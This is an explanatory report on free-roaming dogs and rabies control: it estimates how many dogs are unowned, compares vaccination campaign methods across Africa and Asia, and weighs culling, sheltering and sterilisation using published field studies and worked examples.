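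The percentages are less exact than they look, because the whole estimate of owned dogs rests on only 182 dogs, reported by 2,442 households. The number of unowned dogs is calculated by subtraction, so an error in the owned count becomes a proportionally larger error in the unowned count. Out of the total of 37,869 dogs, the percentages imply about 24,000 owned roaming dogs and 11,250 unowned ones. If households had left out one dog for every ten they reported, the true number of unowned dogs would be about 8,850, more than a fifth lower.

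The subtraction gives a negative number when households report more roaming dogs than the street survey accounts for. Swedberg and colleagues then set the unowned number to zero. This is sensible for a single place, because the true number cannot be negative, but when places are added together, it removes some of the errors that would lower the total and keeps all those that raise it.

A dog that people feed without claiming, like the yellow one, also ends up in the remainder.

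### Working out ownership from vaccination marks

When owners bring their dogs to a clinic to be vaccinated and marked, researchers can use the marks to estimate how many dogs are ownerless. Kayali and colleagues did this in N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, in a study published in 2003, and others have since adapted their model. In the model, every marked dog has an owner, because nobody brings an ownerless dog to be vaccinated. Unmarked dogs in the street are either pets that missed the clinic or ownerless dogs, so any beyond the number of pets likely to have missed it are probably ownerless.

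For example, suppose a village has 100 pet dogs that are vaccinated and marked, and 100 that are neither. Owners keep half of each group at home, and an observer in a passing car sees one in five loose dogs. The observer should see about 10 marked dogs and 10 unmarked ones. If the observer sees 14 unmarked dogs instead, the four extra sightings suggest 20 ownerless dogs, since each dog seen represents five loose dogs.

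But those four sightings could easily be due to chance, and the assumption about confinement may be wrong. If owners had left 70 of the unvaccinated pets loose rather than 50, the observer would expect to see 14 of them, which would explain the count without any ownerless dogs.

In *Domestic dog demographics and estimates of canine vaccination coverage* (2021), Kaneko, Omori and colleagues applied the model in four farming zones of Mazabuka District in southern Zambia. Over a weekend in May 2016, veterinary officers vaccinated dogs free of charge and marked them with coloured spray. The next morning, teams drove along the main roads at 15 to 20 kilometres an hour and counted marked and unmarked dogs. Later that week, interviewers began visiting the area's households. They reached all but 3.6 per cent and recorded 872 dogs.

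The researchers first estimated the number of owned dogs with Chapman's formula, treating vaccination as the first sighting and the household visit as the second. They then described the roadside counts with two equations:

marked dogs seen ~ Bin((1 − c1)V, p)

unmarked dogs seen ~ Bin((1 − c2)U + N, p)

Here V is the number of vaccinated pets, U the number of unvaccinated pets and N the number of ownerless dogs. Owners confine a share c1 of vaccinated pets and a share c2 of unvaccinated pets, and p is the chance that the team sees and records a loose dog. Bin is the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when every dog has the same chance of being seen. N has no confinement term because ownerless dogs are not confined.

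The model is Bayesian: the researchers began with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and narrowed it using the counts. They summarised the resulting spread of likely values for N with a median and a 95 per cent credible interval, which contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model is right.

| Zone | Ownerless dogs, median | 95% interval | Ownerless dogs per 100 owned |
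|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 to 40 | 6 (0 to 23) |
| B | 5 | 0 to 29 | 2 (0 to 10) |
| C | 2 | 0 to 10 | 1 (0 to 8) |
| D | 15 | 0 to 76 | 5 (0 to 23) |

The medians support Kaneko and colleagues' conclusion that ownerless dogs were few, but the intervals are wide. All four include zero, and those for zones A and D extend to nearly one dog in five having no owner. A single drive through each zone was unlikely to give narrower intervals. The researchers acknowledge that they should ideally have repeated the drive, but the veterinary staff had other duties.

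They also assumed that ownerless dogs were as easy to see from the main road as pets were. Dogs that avoid people would be harder to see, so the model would give too low a figure. Dogs that live on roadside rubbish might be easier to see, which would raise the figure.

The same method gave much stranger results in rural Uganda. *Comparing vaccination coverage and dog population demographics* (Akankwatsa, Odoch and colleagues, 2025), a trial of vaccination strategies, surveyed 12 parishes and estimated that between 0.1 and 88.1 per cent of dogs were ownerless. In some parishes the model did not converge. The counts were often tiny or erratic. In Kijongobya, for example, observers saw 44 dogs in the morning and none in the evening. Akankwatsa and colleagues also took their priors for confinement and for the ownerless share from an earlier study in Chad, so where the counts were small, the results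 may partly reflect conditions there. The study is therefore weak evidence that nearly nine in ten dogs are ownerless in any Ugandan parish.

### Are most roaming dogs in Africa ownerless?

Lembo, Hampson and colleagues (2010), in *The Feasibility of Canine Rabies Elimination in Africa*, think many officials have been mistaken in believing that Africa has large numbers of stray dogs that nobody can catch. They report hearing this view at regional rabies meetings and from veterinary and medical officers, and finding it in draft rabies policies. They think the mistake is understandable because unrestrained dogs with no sign of an owner are a common sight.

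The surveys they collected found instead that few dogs were unowned. At three sites in N'Djamena, 1, 8 and 11 per cent of dogs had no owner. The figure was about 7 per cent in Tunisia and 1 per cent at a site in Tanzania that researchers had chosen because people reported many unowned dogs there. *The changing landscape of rabies epidemiology and control* (Cleaveland, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) adds a study of communal farming land in Zimbabwe where every dog had an owner.

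The Tanzanian site appears to be the town of Iringa, described in *Domestic dog demographic structure and dynamics relevant to rabies control planning* (Gsell, Knobel and colleagues, 2012). The researchers visited all 7,993 households in four wards and recorded 2,498 dogs. Vaccinators fitted dogs with reflective collars, first at clinics and then door to door. Observers drove each route twice around midday and twice late at night. In a separate test, 86 per cent of dogs still wore their collars after three days, so the researchers allowed for lost collars. They estimated that under 1 per cent of dogs were feral.

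By "feral" they meant dogs that nobody owned, fed or sheltered, which would exclude the yellow dog, but their calculation could not make that distinction. It would have counted an unmarked dog that no household reported as part of the surplus whether or not somebody fed it, so the low figure probably includes most dogs like him. Some may instead have been counted as owned, if a neighbour who fed a dog told the interviewer it was theirs. Lembo and colleagues define ownership broadly, requiring only that at least one household claims "some responsibility" for the dog.

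Lembo and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have been published. The results from N'Djamena, Iringa and Zambia also come from versions of one model, so they share its weaknesses and are not fully independent. But the resulting errors would have to be enormous for most dogs to be ownerless. Even if ownerless dogs were five times as hard to see as roaming pets, their true share would be about 5 per cent in Iringa and 38 per cent at the N'Djamena site with the highest figure.

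The evidence is therefore strong enough to reject the general claim about Africa, but not to estimate the share of unowned dogs in a town that nobody has surveyed. We can infer even less from it about other continents. In the Bangladeshi cities, 32 and 41 per cent of dogs were unowned. In Ilocos Norte, a Philippine province, Dizon and colleagues report that adding estimated strays raised the ratio from one dog per 3.8 people to one per 2.24, which would make about two dogs in five unowned. However, the two ratios come from surveys two years apart, and the true share is lower if the later survey counted any roaming pets twice, once at home and once in the street.

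### How the mistake affected policy

Poor records probably helped the belief spread. Iringa's veterinary office had records of 1,240 dogs, while Gsell and colleagues estimated that the town had 7,619 owned dogs. In Matadi, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the government clinic assumed there were 873 dogs, but *Dog Ecology, Bite Incidence, and Disease Awareness*, a household survey, put the number of owned dogs at 8,113. An official who trusted such figures might reasonably take the thousands of uncounted dogs in the streets for strays.

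Cleaveland and colleagues write that policymakers across Africa were reluctant to pay for vaccination because they believed most dogs had nobody to bring them to free clinics, and that they put resources into culling and other ineffective measures instead. When those measures failed to stop rabies, field staff lost heart and officials became more convinced that the disease was beyond control. Neither Cleaveland and colleagues nor Lembo and colleagues measured how much money the belief diverted, and Lembo and colleagues list several other obstacles, including small veterinary budgets and the low priority that health ministries gave to rabies. The belief was probably one of several causes of neglect, but a survey could correct it.

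Planners can also underestimate how many dogs are unowned. Applying Iringa's 1 per cent to the study area in Narayanganj would give about 145 unowned dogs among its 14,500, but the Bangladeshi survey implies about 5,900. Teams there that waited at temporary clinics for people to bring dogs reached far fewer dogs than teams that went out to catch them.

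## Vaccinating dogs with one owner, several owners or none

About 70 per cent of the dogs at the Bangladeshi sites had owners, but the temporary clinics reached few of them. Owners help a clinic only if they hear about it, have time to go and can get their dogs there. Other campaigns send vaccinators to the dogs, and some don't need an owner's help. The share of dogs a campaign must vaccinate depends on how easily rabies spreads and how quickly vaccinated dogs die.

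### How many dogs need to be immune

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads with the basic reproduction number, R0. For dog rabies, this is the average number of dogs that one rabid dog infects when no other dog is immune. If a share v of the dogs is immune, a rabid dog infects only R0 × (1 − v) others on average. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which happens when

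v > 1 − 1/R0

Published estimates of R0 for dog rabies are low, generally between 1 and 2. Hampson and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2009 from outbreaks in several parts of the world. The share of dogs that must be immune to stop sustained spread is 17 per cent if R0 is 1.2, 33 per cent if it is 1.5, and 50 per cent if it is 2. Measles spreads so easily that more than nine people in ten need to be immune.

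WHO nevertheless asks for at least 70 per cent. The 2018 report of its expert consultation explains that coverage has to stay high enough between campaigns while dogs are born, die and move around. Suppose a team vaccinates 700 of a town's 1,000 dogs. Over the next year 30 per cent of the dogs die, whether vaccinated or not, and unvaccinated dogs replace them all. The number of vaccinated dogs falls to 490:

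0.70 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.49

Coverage of 49 per cent is just below the threshold for an R0 of 2. With a steady death rate, coverage would have fallen below 50 per cent after about eleven months, so a yearly campaign would be only just frequent enough. If 40 per cent of the dogs died, coverage would fall to 42 per cent by the end of the year. Coverage also falls if the number of dogs grows. If the town still lost 30 per cent but ended the year with 1,100 dogs, the 490 vaccinated survivors would be 45 per cent of the total.

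Vaccinating 70 per cent of dogs at the start leaves a margin for the fall in coverage over the following months. A campaign that reaches 60 per cent can still reduce rabies for a while, but the next one is due sooner.

Coverage also depends on whether the next campaign reaches different dogs. If it again vaccinates a random 70 per cent, it will reach seven in ten of the unprotected dogs and raise coverage from 49 to about 85 per cent, provided the first year's vaccine still works. WHO advises using vaccines that last at least two years. But if people bring the same sort of dog every time, coverage only returns to 70 per cent, and the dogs that nobody brings stay unprotected however many campaigns the town runs.

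Many of the replacements are puppies. Owners and vaccinators often think puppies are too young to vaccinate, and some manufacturers and national guidelines advise against it. WHO recommends vaccinating even newborns, citing studies in South Africa, Tunisia and Tanzania in which puppies under three months old responded well to good vaccines.

Averages can also hide gaps. If nine of ten equal-sized villages vaccinate 78 per cent of their dogs and the tenth is missed, the district still reports 70 per cent coverage, but rabies can go on spreading in the tenth village. WHO warns that missing even a small proportion of communities may keep the disease going.

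### What people have to do under each method

Vaccinators wait at a central point, such as a table outside a school, for somebody to bring the dog. That person needs to know the date, be free that day and control the dog on the way. WHO reports that people usually attend in sufficient numbers only if the post is less than 500 metres away, or about a ten-minute walk. The method suits the brown bitch from the market street if a member of her family is at home.

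A door-to-door team goes to each house, so somebody there only has to hold the dog for a minute. This helps people who cannot leave work or who have more dogs than they can lead at once, but it doesn't work if nobody is home or the dog is out.

Catching teams can vaccinate dogs that nobody claims. In Bangladesh, a team consisted of a vaccinator, two catchers, a porter and a data recorder. Such a team could net the black dog at the dump, vaccinate him, mark him with paint and let him go. WHO says catchers should be trained, because clumsy handling injures dogs and people and may make the dogs harder to catch next time. It also strongly recommends vaccinating catchers against rabies beforehand.

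Oral baits allow a vaccinator to vaccinate a dog without touching it. Each bait contains a sachet of vaccine, which the dog must burst by chewing so that the vaccine wets the lining of its mouth. A dog that swallows the bait whole may get no protection. Injection produces a strong immune response in more than 95 per cent of properly vaccinated dogs, and WHO says that baits cannot be guaranteed to do as well. It therefore recommends baits as a supplement, for dogs that a team cannot inject under normal conditions. These include confined pets that nobody can handle, such as a guard dog in a builder's yard.

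Oral vaccines contain live virus, either a weakened rabies virus or another virus that carries part of it, so people should not handle the baits or touch a dog's mouth for at least an hour after it eats one. Handing baits directly to dogs keeps the risk of human exposure small. In Tunisia, nobody came into contact with the vaccine when teams distributed baits door to door, but the contact rate was 1.4 per cent when they laid baits along set lines. A risk assessment for Haiti, which assumed that nobody exposed received treatment, put expected human deaths from handed-out baits at less than one per billion.

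By 2018, teams had tried vaccine baits on dogs only in fairly small field trials, and WHO advised countries to run pilot studies before using baits widely. Licensing was another obstacle, because many countries with dog rabies have no agency able to license the baits, and countries with such an agency usually have no dog rabies and so little reason to use them.

Where "no single owner claims responsibility for vaccination", WHO suggests that trained professionals catch and restrain the dog. It gives the same advice for dogs whose owners cannot handle them. The vaccinator has the same problem in both cases, so treating them alike makes sense, but it would mean sending a catcher for the yellow dog when the butcher could hold him. Hiby includes a cheaper option, asking the people who feed and care for community dogs to point them out and help handle them.

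### How many unowned dogs a campaign has to reach

In the Bangladeshi survey, 70.3 per cent of dogs had an owner. If a campaign vaccinated 80 per cent of those and no others, overall coverage would be

0.703 × 0.80 = 0.56

or 56 per cent. Reaching 70 per cent would take another 13.8 percentage points from the 29.7 per cent of dogs without owners, so the teams would have to vaccinate about 46 per cent of them. The same calculation gives very different answers elsewhere.

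| Place | Dogs with owners | Coverage if 80% of owned dogs are vaccinated | Share of unowned dogs needed to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Malawi | 99.2% | 79% | None |
| Meghna, Bangladesh | 85.3% | 68% | 12% |
| Negombo, Sri Lanka | 83.2% | 67% | 20% |
| All four Bangladeshi sites | 70.3% | 56% | 46% |
| Narayanganj, Bangladesh | 59.3% | 47% | 55% |

Vaccinating every owned dog in Narayanganj would still leave the city 11 percentage points short of vaccinating 70 per cent of all its dogs. A campaign that vaccinates 80 per cent of owned dogs and no unowned dogs can reach that target only if at least 87.5 per cent of all dogs have owners.

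Eighty per cent is also a lot to expect. If only 60 per cent of the owned dogs across the four Bangladeshi sites were vaccinated, the teams would need to vaccinate 94 per cent of the unowned ones to make up the difference. Going back for more of the owned dogs would usually be easier.

### Central points with and without home visits

*Implementation of a mass canine rabies vaccination campaign* (Sánchez-Soriano, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) describes a campaign by the charity Mission Rabies in three districts of southern Malawi in 2017. People brought 55,526 dogs to central points for vaccination, and teams going door to door vaccinated another 33,506. In a follow-up survey, owners reported that 83.4 per cent of their dogs had been vaccinated, and the figure was above 75 per cent in all five regions surveyed. The survey left out unowned dogs, but there were too few of them to change the result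 much.

The central points alone reached only about 52 per cent of the estimated 107,574 dogs, although nearly every dog had an owner. They might have reached more if no home visits had followed, since some owners may have known a team would come to them. When the door-to-door teams asked 11,421 owners why they had not gone to a central point, 34 per cent had not heard about it, 21 per cent had been unavailable, 17 per cent said it was too far and 16 per cent had trouble handling the dog.

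Mission Rabies and a local charity, the Dogstar Foundation, had used much the same plan the year before in Negombo, a city on Sri Lanka's west coast. *Development of a high number, high coverage dog rabies vaccination programme* (Sánchez-Soriano, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) reports that 4,382 dogs came to 146 central points and that door-to-door teams vaccinated 3,422 more, using nets for roaming dogs that would not approach them. Observers in a three-wheeled taxi then drove every passable road looking for paint marks and collars. They saw 1,576 dogs, and 75.8 per cent had a mark or collar. The figure covers only 24 of the 33 wards, because an untrained surveyor had collected the data in the other nine.

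Researchers estimated that Negombo had 8,370 dogs, so 7,804 vaccinations should mean coverage of 93 per cent, which is higher than the survey found. Either the city had more dogs than estimated or many had lost their marks before the survey. Depending on which coverage figure is more accurate, the central points alone reached between 43 and 52 per cent of the dogs.

Fifty-five per cent of the dogs at those central points were already up to date with their vaccinations. Vaccinating them again did no harm, and WHO recommends it because turning people away is confusing. But the clinics newly protected fewer dogs than they vaccinated.

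*Rabies vaccinations at the rural–urban divide* (Chazya, Mulenga and colleagues, 2025) evaluates two dog vaccination campaigns in Zambia. In rural Itezhi-tezhi in 2021, teams started each day at a central point and then went door to door. They vaccinated 3,930 dogs, and owners in surveyed households reported that 70 per cent of their dogs had been vaccinated. In Lusaka, the capital, teams stayed at 13 central points in 2022 and vaccinated 6,054 dogs. Coverage in surveyed households was 43 per cent, but most of those households were near a vaccination point. After allowing for distance, the researchers estimated coverage at 35 per cent, or 52 per cent including dogs that private vets had vaccinated in the past year.

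The researchers calculated that neither place had any unowned dogs, so strays cannot explain Lusaka's lower coverage. The home visits probably account for much of the difference, although the two campaigns also differed in other ways. In Lusaka, 46 per cent of dog owners had not heard about the campaign before it began, compared with 9 per cent in Itezhi-tezhi.

Roaming dogs had the lowest vaccination coverage where people had to bring them to a central point. In Lusaka, counting private vaccinations, coverage was 68 per cent for confined dogs, 58 per cent for dogs that sometimes roamed and 25 per cent for dogs that always roamed, though the last group was small. In Itezhi-tezhi, where teams came to the house, coverage was slightly higher for roaming dogs (74 per cent) than for confined ones (67 per cent). Vaccinating at a central point can therefore miss the dogs that matter most for rabies.

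Chazya and colleagues estimate that adding central vaccination points in Lusaka could raise coverage to at most about 60 per cent, and only if every owner lived within 500 metres of one, which would take more than 450 sites across the district. Nearly everyone who attended had walked or carried their dog there, and coverage fell from 58 per cent within 200 metres of a site to 41 per cent beyond 1,500 metres.

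### Bringing the clinic to where people already are

Better publicity and a more familiar place can also improve attendance. In 2023, Akankwatsa and colleagues tried four kinds of campaign, each in three parishes of Kyegegwa, a rural district of Uganda, and all four still required someone to bring the dog.

| Where vaccination took place | Mean coverage of owned dogs | Range across parishes |
|---|---|---|
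| Ordinary central points | 29.5% | One parish only |
| Schools, at weekends | 53.9% | 27.4% to 79.5% |
| Livestock vaccination sessions | 66.2% | 53.5% to 86.0% |
| Health outreach sessions for people | 74.5% | 63.7% to 88.4% |

Health workers reminding mothers about children's immunisations told them they could have their dogs vaccinated at the same place. Many mothers brought the children first and then went home for the dog, possibly because they were afraid to have both there at once.

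The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. The researchers deliberately matched each campaign to a different sub-county, putting the school campaign where there were many schools and the health campaign where there was an active health centre. Part of the health campaign ran in a refugee settlement where people valued dogs highly and an official helped to publicise it. The ordinary central points came first, when the teams had least practice, and there were only five, compared with 13 for the health campaign.

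In the parish with the lowest coverage in the school campaign, people kept dogs for hunting, so many owned dogs were away during the day and out of the campaign's reach. One evening the researchers met a man coming home from a hunt with 17 dogs, none of which had been vaccinated.

### Catching teams in Bangladesh

The Bangladeshi trial is a better test of method because Swedberg and colleagues divided each of four sites into three zones and assigned the methods at random. One zone had ordinary catching teams. In another, managers followed the results on a smartphone app and redirected the catching teams each day. In the third, small clinics moved every two or three hours between markets, schools and mosques.

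Averaged over three ways of estimating the number of dogs, coverage was 45 per cent for the catching teams with live data, 37 per cent for the ordinary catching teams and 16 per cent for the moving clinics. The difference between the two kinds of catching team could easily be due to chance. The clinics were at a disadvantage because they had two teams per zone, while the catching zones had four, or eight in the largest site. But each clinic vaccinator also treated only about 18 dogs a day, half as many as a vaccinator on a catching team.

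No method vaccinated 70 per cent of the dogs on average. The highest estimate, based on marked dogs seen in the street, was 69 per cent for the catching teams with live data, but it was probably too high because the surveyors had mostly walked where the vaccinators had been. Estimates based on the number of people per dog put both kinds of catching team at about 30 per cent and the clinics at 8 per cent. The catching teams did better than the clinics whichever way the researchers estimated the number of dogs.

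Ownerless dogs only partly explain the clinics' low coverage. About 70 per cent of the dogs across all the sites had owners. If the same was true in the clinics' zones, coverage of 16 per cent means the clinics also missed more than three-quarters of the owned dogs.

### Speed and cost

According to Chazya and colleagues, central points are usually the cheapest method and the easiest to organise. In southern Malawi, a team at a central point vaccinated about 68 dogs a day, compared with 33 for a team going door to door. The daily averages in Zambia were 143 in Lusaka and 71 in Itezhi-tezhi. Central points were about twice as fast in both comparisons, but they are efficient only if people bring their dogs. In Bangladesh, catching dogs was twice as fast as using central points.

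These figures are in dogs per day. A cost per dog would also have to include vehicles, wages, nets and the owners' time. Akankwatsa and colleagues left the cost of the Ugandan campaigns to a later paper.

WHO cites a study in Chad in which charging owners lowered coverage and raised the cost of each vaccination, presumably because the campaign's fixed costs were spread over fewer dogs. People in the Philippines were willing to pay 1.67 dollars on average to have a dog vaccinated. The butcher might well pay that for his own dog, but he has less reason to pay it for one he shares with two neighbours and does not claim as his.

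### Where rabies stopped and where it came back

Campaigns in N'Djamena vaccinated 70 per cent of dogs in 2012 and 2013. WHO reports that the yearly rate of dog rabies then fell from 0.7 cases per 1,000 dogs in 2012 to 0.07 in 2014. The city had no reported cases for more than nine months, and a transmission model suggested that the virus had stopped circulating there. Rabies reappeared in 2015 and 2016, first on the outskirts and then in the centre.

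WHO attributes the return to infection from outside and concludes that campaigns need to be coordinated across a wider region. Turnover in the dog population would have made the return easier. If nobody had vaccinated dogs after 2013 and 30 per cent had died each year, coverage would have fallen to about 34 per cent within two years, which is low enough for an outbreak if R0 is above 1.5.

The Indian state of Goa has had more lasting success. Its teams reviewed their data daily and returned to areas they had missed. Chazya and colleagues report that the state has been declared free of human deaths from dog rabies, though this does not mean its dogs are free of the virus. According to WHO, Latin American countries have cut cases by more than 90 per cent since 1983, mainly by vaccinating over 50 million dogs a year.

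Bangladesh's national programme relies on catching teams and has trained several thousand catchers. The country told WHO that human rabies cases had fallen from more than 2,000 a year before 2011 to fewer than 200 in 2016. Swedberg and colleagues cite a much higher estimate of 1,010 to 2,200 deaths a year, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In 2019, its busiest year between 2018 and 2023, the programme vaccinated about 625,000 dogs, or 37.5 per cent of the estimated national total. It worked in 33 of the country's 64 districts that year, but in only 13 in 2023.

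### Does ownership or accessibility matter more?

If ownership decided how well a campaign did, coverage should fall as the share of owned dogs falls. It does so only loosely.

| Campaign | Dogs with owners | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itezhi-tezhi | Nearly all | Central points and home visits | 70% |
| Lusaka | Nearly all | Central points | 35% |
| Southern Malawi | 99% | Central points and home visits | 83% |
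| Negombo | 83% | Central points, home visits and nets | 76% |
| Bangladesh | 70% | Moving clinics | 16% |
| Bangladesh | 70% | Catching teams | 37% to 45% |

Negombo had far more unowned dogs than Lusaka but reached about twice the coverage. In Bangladesh, coverage changed with the vaccination method although the mix of dogs was much the same. Researchers measured coverage differently in each country, so small differences mean little, but survey differences alone are unlikely to explain the wide gap between Lusaka and Negombo.

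Accessibility explains this pattern better, as long as it is judged before the campaign. Calling a dog accessible because somebody managed to vaccinate it would be circular. Accessibility also depends on the vaccination method, since a dog that will never walk to a school on a rope may stand quietly in its own yard.

Many owned dogs are hard to handle. In Lusaka, 42 per cent of owners said they could not easily walk their dog on a leash. In Negombo, 279 people said they missed the central vaccination point because they had trouble handling the dog, and 146 said it was because the dog was really a stray or only semi-owned. A larger group, 1,035 people, had not heard about the campaign.

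Trained teams overcame most of these handling problems. The door-to-door teams in Malawi failed to vaccinate only 3 per cent of the dogs they found, about 1,000 because of handling problems and about 500 because the owner refused. In Negombo, refusals outnumbered handling problems among the few dogs the teams could not vaccinate. Owners can therefore hinder vaccination as well as help it, and refusal is unlikely when a dog has no owner.

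There is less evidence about unowned dogs that a feeder can hold. In Lusaka, 85 of 530 households said they gave some care to unowned dogs, even though the researchers had estimated that there were none. Most of these households put out food, and 19 provided veterinary care, which usually requires somebody to handle the dog. A vaccinator could probably have reached those dogs by asking the right household. But none of these campaigns tested how many unclaimed dogs a team could vaccinate with a feeder's help, so Hiby's advice to recruit feeders is sensible but largely untested.

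Having an owner may matter more in later years, when dogs need revaccinating. Many dogs at Negombo's central vaccination points were already up to date, which suggests that some owners have their dogs vaccinated repeatedly without anyone coming to fetch them. The butcher can hold the yellow dog this year, but the team will have to remember to ask him again next year.

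## Reducing dog numbers by killing, sheltering and sterilisation

Vaccination teams have to come back every year because some dogs die and unvaccinated ones replace them. This turnover also makes it hard to reduce the number of dogs. A city can kill, shelter or sterilise thousands and still have just as many on its streets a few years later if new dogs keep coming from the same sources.

### Where unowned dogs come from

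Some unowned dogs are born on the street, some are pets that their owners abandoned or lost, and others wander in from the next district. They leave the unowned population when they die, move away or find a home. The University of Edinburgh's *An evidence-based approach to dog population management*, a guide for people who run sterilisation programmes, calls human behaviour the biggest single influence on how many dogs enter and leave this population, since people decide whether to let a pet breed, abandon its puppies or take in a dog.

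Imagine a town where the number of unowned dogs holds steady at 1,000. The yearly flows might look like this:

| Flow | Dogs a year |
|---|---|
| Street-born puppies that survive their first year | +200 |
| Abandoned pets | +100 |
| Lost pets and dogs from elsewhere | +50 |
| Deaths, not counting puppies | −300 |
| Adoptions | −50 |

Taylor and colleagues cite a study in West Bengal, India, in which 82 per cent of puppies died within a year. At that rate, the town's bitches would have to give birth to about 1,100 puppies for 200 to survive.

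Food, water, shelter and people's tolerance limit how many dogs a place can support. When numbers fall well below that limit, the remaining dogs have more to eat and more of their puppies probably survive. About 900 puppies die in the imaginary town every year, so if more of them lived, they could replace many of the dogs removed.

Adoption may reduce the number of adult street dogs by less than the number of dogs adopted. Fielding, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Managing free-roaming domestic dog populations using surgical sterilisation*, surveyed 2,670 households in Goa, India, that cared for a dog. About 78 per cent of the roaming dogs in their care came from local streets, and people had taken in nearly all of these before the dogs were a year old. Many would have died as puppies if nobody had taken them in.

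### What researchers have measured

The review by Smith and colleagues is the fullest survey of what dog programmes had achieved up to 2018, and it shows how little anyone had tested. The reviewers narrowed 4,863 search results to 39 papers from 15 countries, about a quarter of them from India. Thirteen papers covered only sterilisation or contraception, seven culling, two sheltering and one taxes on dogs. The other 16 covered combinations of methods, which makes it hard to tell which method produced the results.

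Fourteen of the 39 papers relied entirely on modelling. Only 17 per cent of the field studies had a control population of similar dogs outside the programme. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether numbers fell because of the programme or something else, such as an outbreak of canine distemper. About a third of the field studies did not report what share of the dogs the programme had reached. All the papers that directly compared methods used models to do so.

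Thirty-six papers covered roaming dogs both with and without owners, and 26 of these counted them as a single group. A combined count can fall even when the total number of dogs stays the same. If 600 of a town's 1,000 roaming dogs have owners, and the owners of 200 of these start keeping them in, the count falls by 20 per cent without any change in the number of unowned dogs.

### Killing

Culling increases deaths but does not address births or abandonment. WHO has advised against it as a way of controlling numbers since 1990, but Taylor and colleagues cite a survey in which 46 of 76 countries said that killing free-roaming dogs was official policy. Poorer countries often poison or shoot dogs, while richer ones more commonly use lethal injection.

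Suppose the imaginary town kills 400 of its 1,000 dogs in a week. The remaining 600 have about 670 puppies over the next year. With more food for each dog, perhaps 40 per cent of the puppies survive instead of 18 per cent, which adds about 270 young dogs. Abandoned pets and other arrivals add 150. Subtracting the usual deaths and adoptions leaves about 810 dogs a year after the cull. If 30 per cent of puppies survive in the second year, the town has nearly 950 dogs by the end of it. The survival rates are guesses, but the town would have to keep killing dogs to keep numbers down.

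The cull would also make vaccination coverage fall faster. If 70 per cent of the dogs had been vaccinated just beforehand, and the cull killed vaccinated and unvaccinated dogs at the same rate, coverage a year later would be about 34 per cent, compared with about 46 per cent without the cull. Coverage would be lower because young, unvaccinated dogs make up more of the population after a cull.

Taylor and colleagues write in their review that culling may lead people to withhold dogs from vaccination, both at the time and in later campaigns. People also move dogs out of the area to save them, which can carry rabies to new places. The review cites research on Bali for this, and lists Indonesia, Ecuador and Bangladesh among the countries where mass culling had no lasting effect on rabies. Taylor and colleagues also think it unlikely that lower dog density clearly slows the spread of the virus,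 so even a successful reduction in dog numbers might not help much.

There is less evidence about how culling affects dog numbers than about how it affects rabies. Smith and colleagues found no field study that measured its effect on the size of a dog population. They suspect that culls are under-reported, since the public dislikes them and some are carried out by people who put down poison on their own initiative. The claim that numbers soon recover therefore rests on models and scattered reports. Taylor and colleagues cite cases of rapid replacement by younger dogs, and *It’s just one piece of the puzzle…*, a study of practitioners' views on sterilisation, cites others in its introduction. The claim is reasonable, given how many puppies normally die, but nobody seems to know how long recovery usually takes.

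Killing dogs did briefly reduce one disease, visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection that sandflies carry between dogs and people. In one Brazilian study that Smith and colleagues review, the share of dogs infected fell by 66 to 69 per cent over 14 months after 8 per cent of the dogs were killed. A second study, which had a control area, found a 26 per cent fall among dogs at first, but after four years the difference between the two areas was no longer statistically significant. Cases in children fell from 12 to 2 per 1,000 people a year.

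These results are a poor guide to mass culling because the review groups the killing of infected dogs with indiscriminate killing. A programme that removed only 8 per cent of dogs but cut infection by two thirds probably targeted infected ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the benefit for dogs faded because other animals also carry the parasite, or because the dog population recovered.

Heavy killing over several years may achieve more. A programme in Cyprus in the 1970s culled 67 per cent of stray dogs and sterilised 8 per cent over four years, and infection with a tapeworm that also harms people fell by 80 per cent among dogs. The study's design could not show that the programme caused the fall. But Smith and colleagues point out that any method can work if it is intense enough, so the claim that culling never works is too strong. For culling to work, a city would have to kill most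 of its street dogs and keep killing the dogs that replaced them.

Ownership affects which dogs a cull kills. A family that hears about a cull can keep its dog indoors, and if the dog dies anyway, the family may well get an unvaccinated puppy. A community-owned dog that lives outside a butcher's shop has people who would miss him but no home to shut him in, and he takes food from strangers. He is probably easier to poison than an unowned dog at the dump that runs from everyone. A cull may therefore kill many of the dogs that a vaccinator could most easily have reached and leave the ones that must be caught with a net.

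### Sheltering and adoption

The number of dogs a shelter can take off the street depends on how quickly people adopt them. Suppose the imaginary town builds a shelter with 200 places, which fills in the first year. If each dog stays for five years, only 40 places come free each year, and the number of dogs on the street eventually settles at about 730. If the shelter finds each dog a home within three months, it can take in 800 dogs a year, more than enough for a town this size. A shelter that does this costs little more to build, but it needs 800 households a year that want a dog.

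Taylor and colleagues write that shelters usually take in far more dogs than people adopt. They collected estimates of the share of shelter dogs that staff put down: about 10 per cent in the United Kingdom, over 30 per cent in Australia, over 40 per cent in Brazil and 40 to 50 per cent in the United States. These figures date from 2017 or earlier. Some countries forbid killing healthy dogs, and shelters there can become overcrowded with dogs that will never leave.

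Shelters are also expensive. American charities spent an estimated 2.5 billion dollars a year on unwanted pets, and public animal-control bodies spent up to another billion. Most low-income countries that answered an international survey said shelters were too expensive.

A shelter can also lead more owners to give up their dogs. Some take the dog to the shelter, and others leave it in the street, assuming the shelter will collect it. In the imaginary town, the slow-moving shelter frees 40 places a year. If 40 more owners a year abandon a dog because the shelter exists, the number on the street goes back up to 1,000 and the town has another 200 dogs to feed.

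Models give conflicting results on whether sheltering or sterilisation reduces dog numbers more. Smith and colleagues describe an Italian model in which taking 10 per cent more dogs into shelters each year reduced the number of roaming dogs by 3 per cent over ten years, while catching 20 to 40 per cent more dogs for sterilisation reduced it by 34 per cent. In another model, which used data from several countries, adoption through shelters was more effective than sterilisation. The difference probably depends on whether shelters rehome the dogs or just keep them.

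Some successful shelters mainly do something other than house dogs. Taylor and colleagues discuss one in the Turkish city of Erzurum that was credited with a 30 per cent fall in bites by dogs with suspected rabies. It mainly sterilised and vaccinated dogs and then let them go, so the vaccine may explain the fall.

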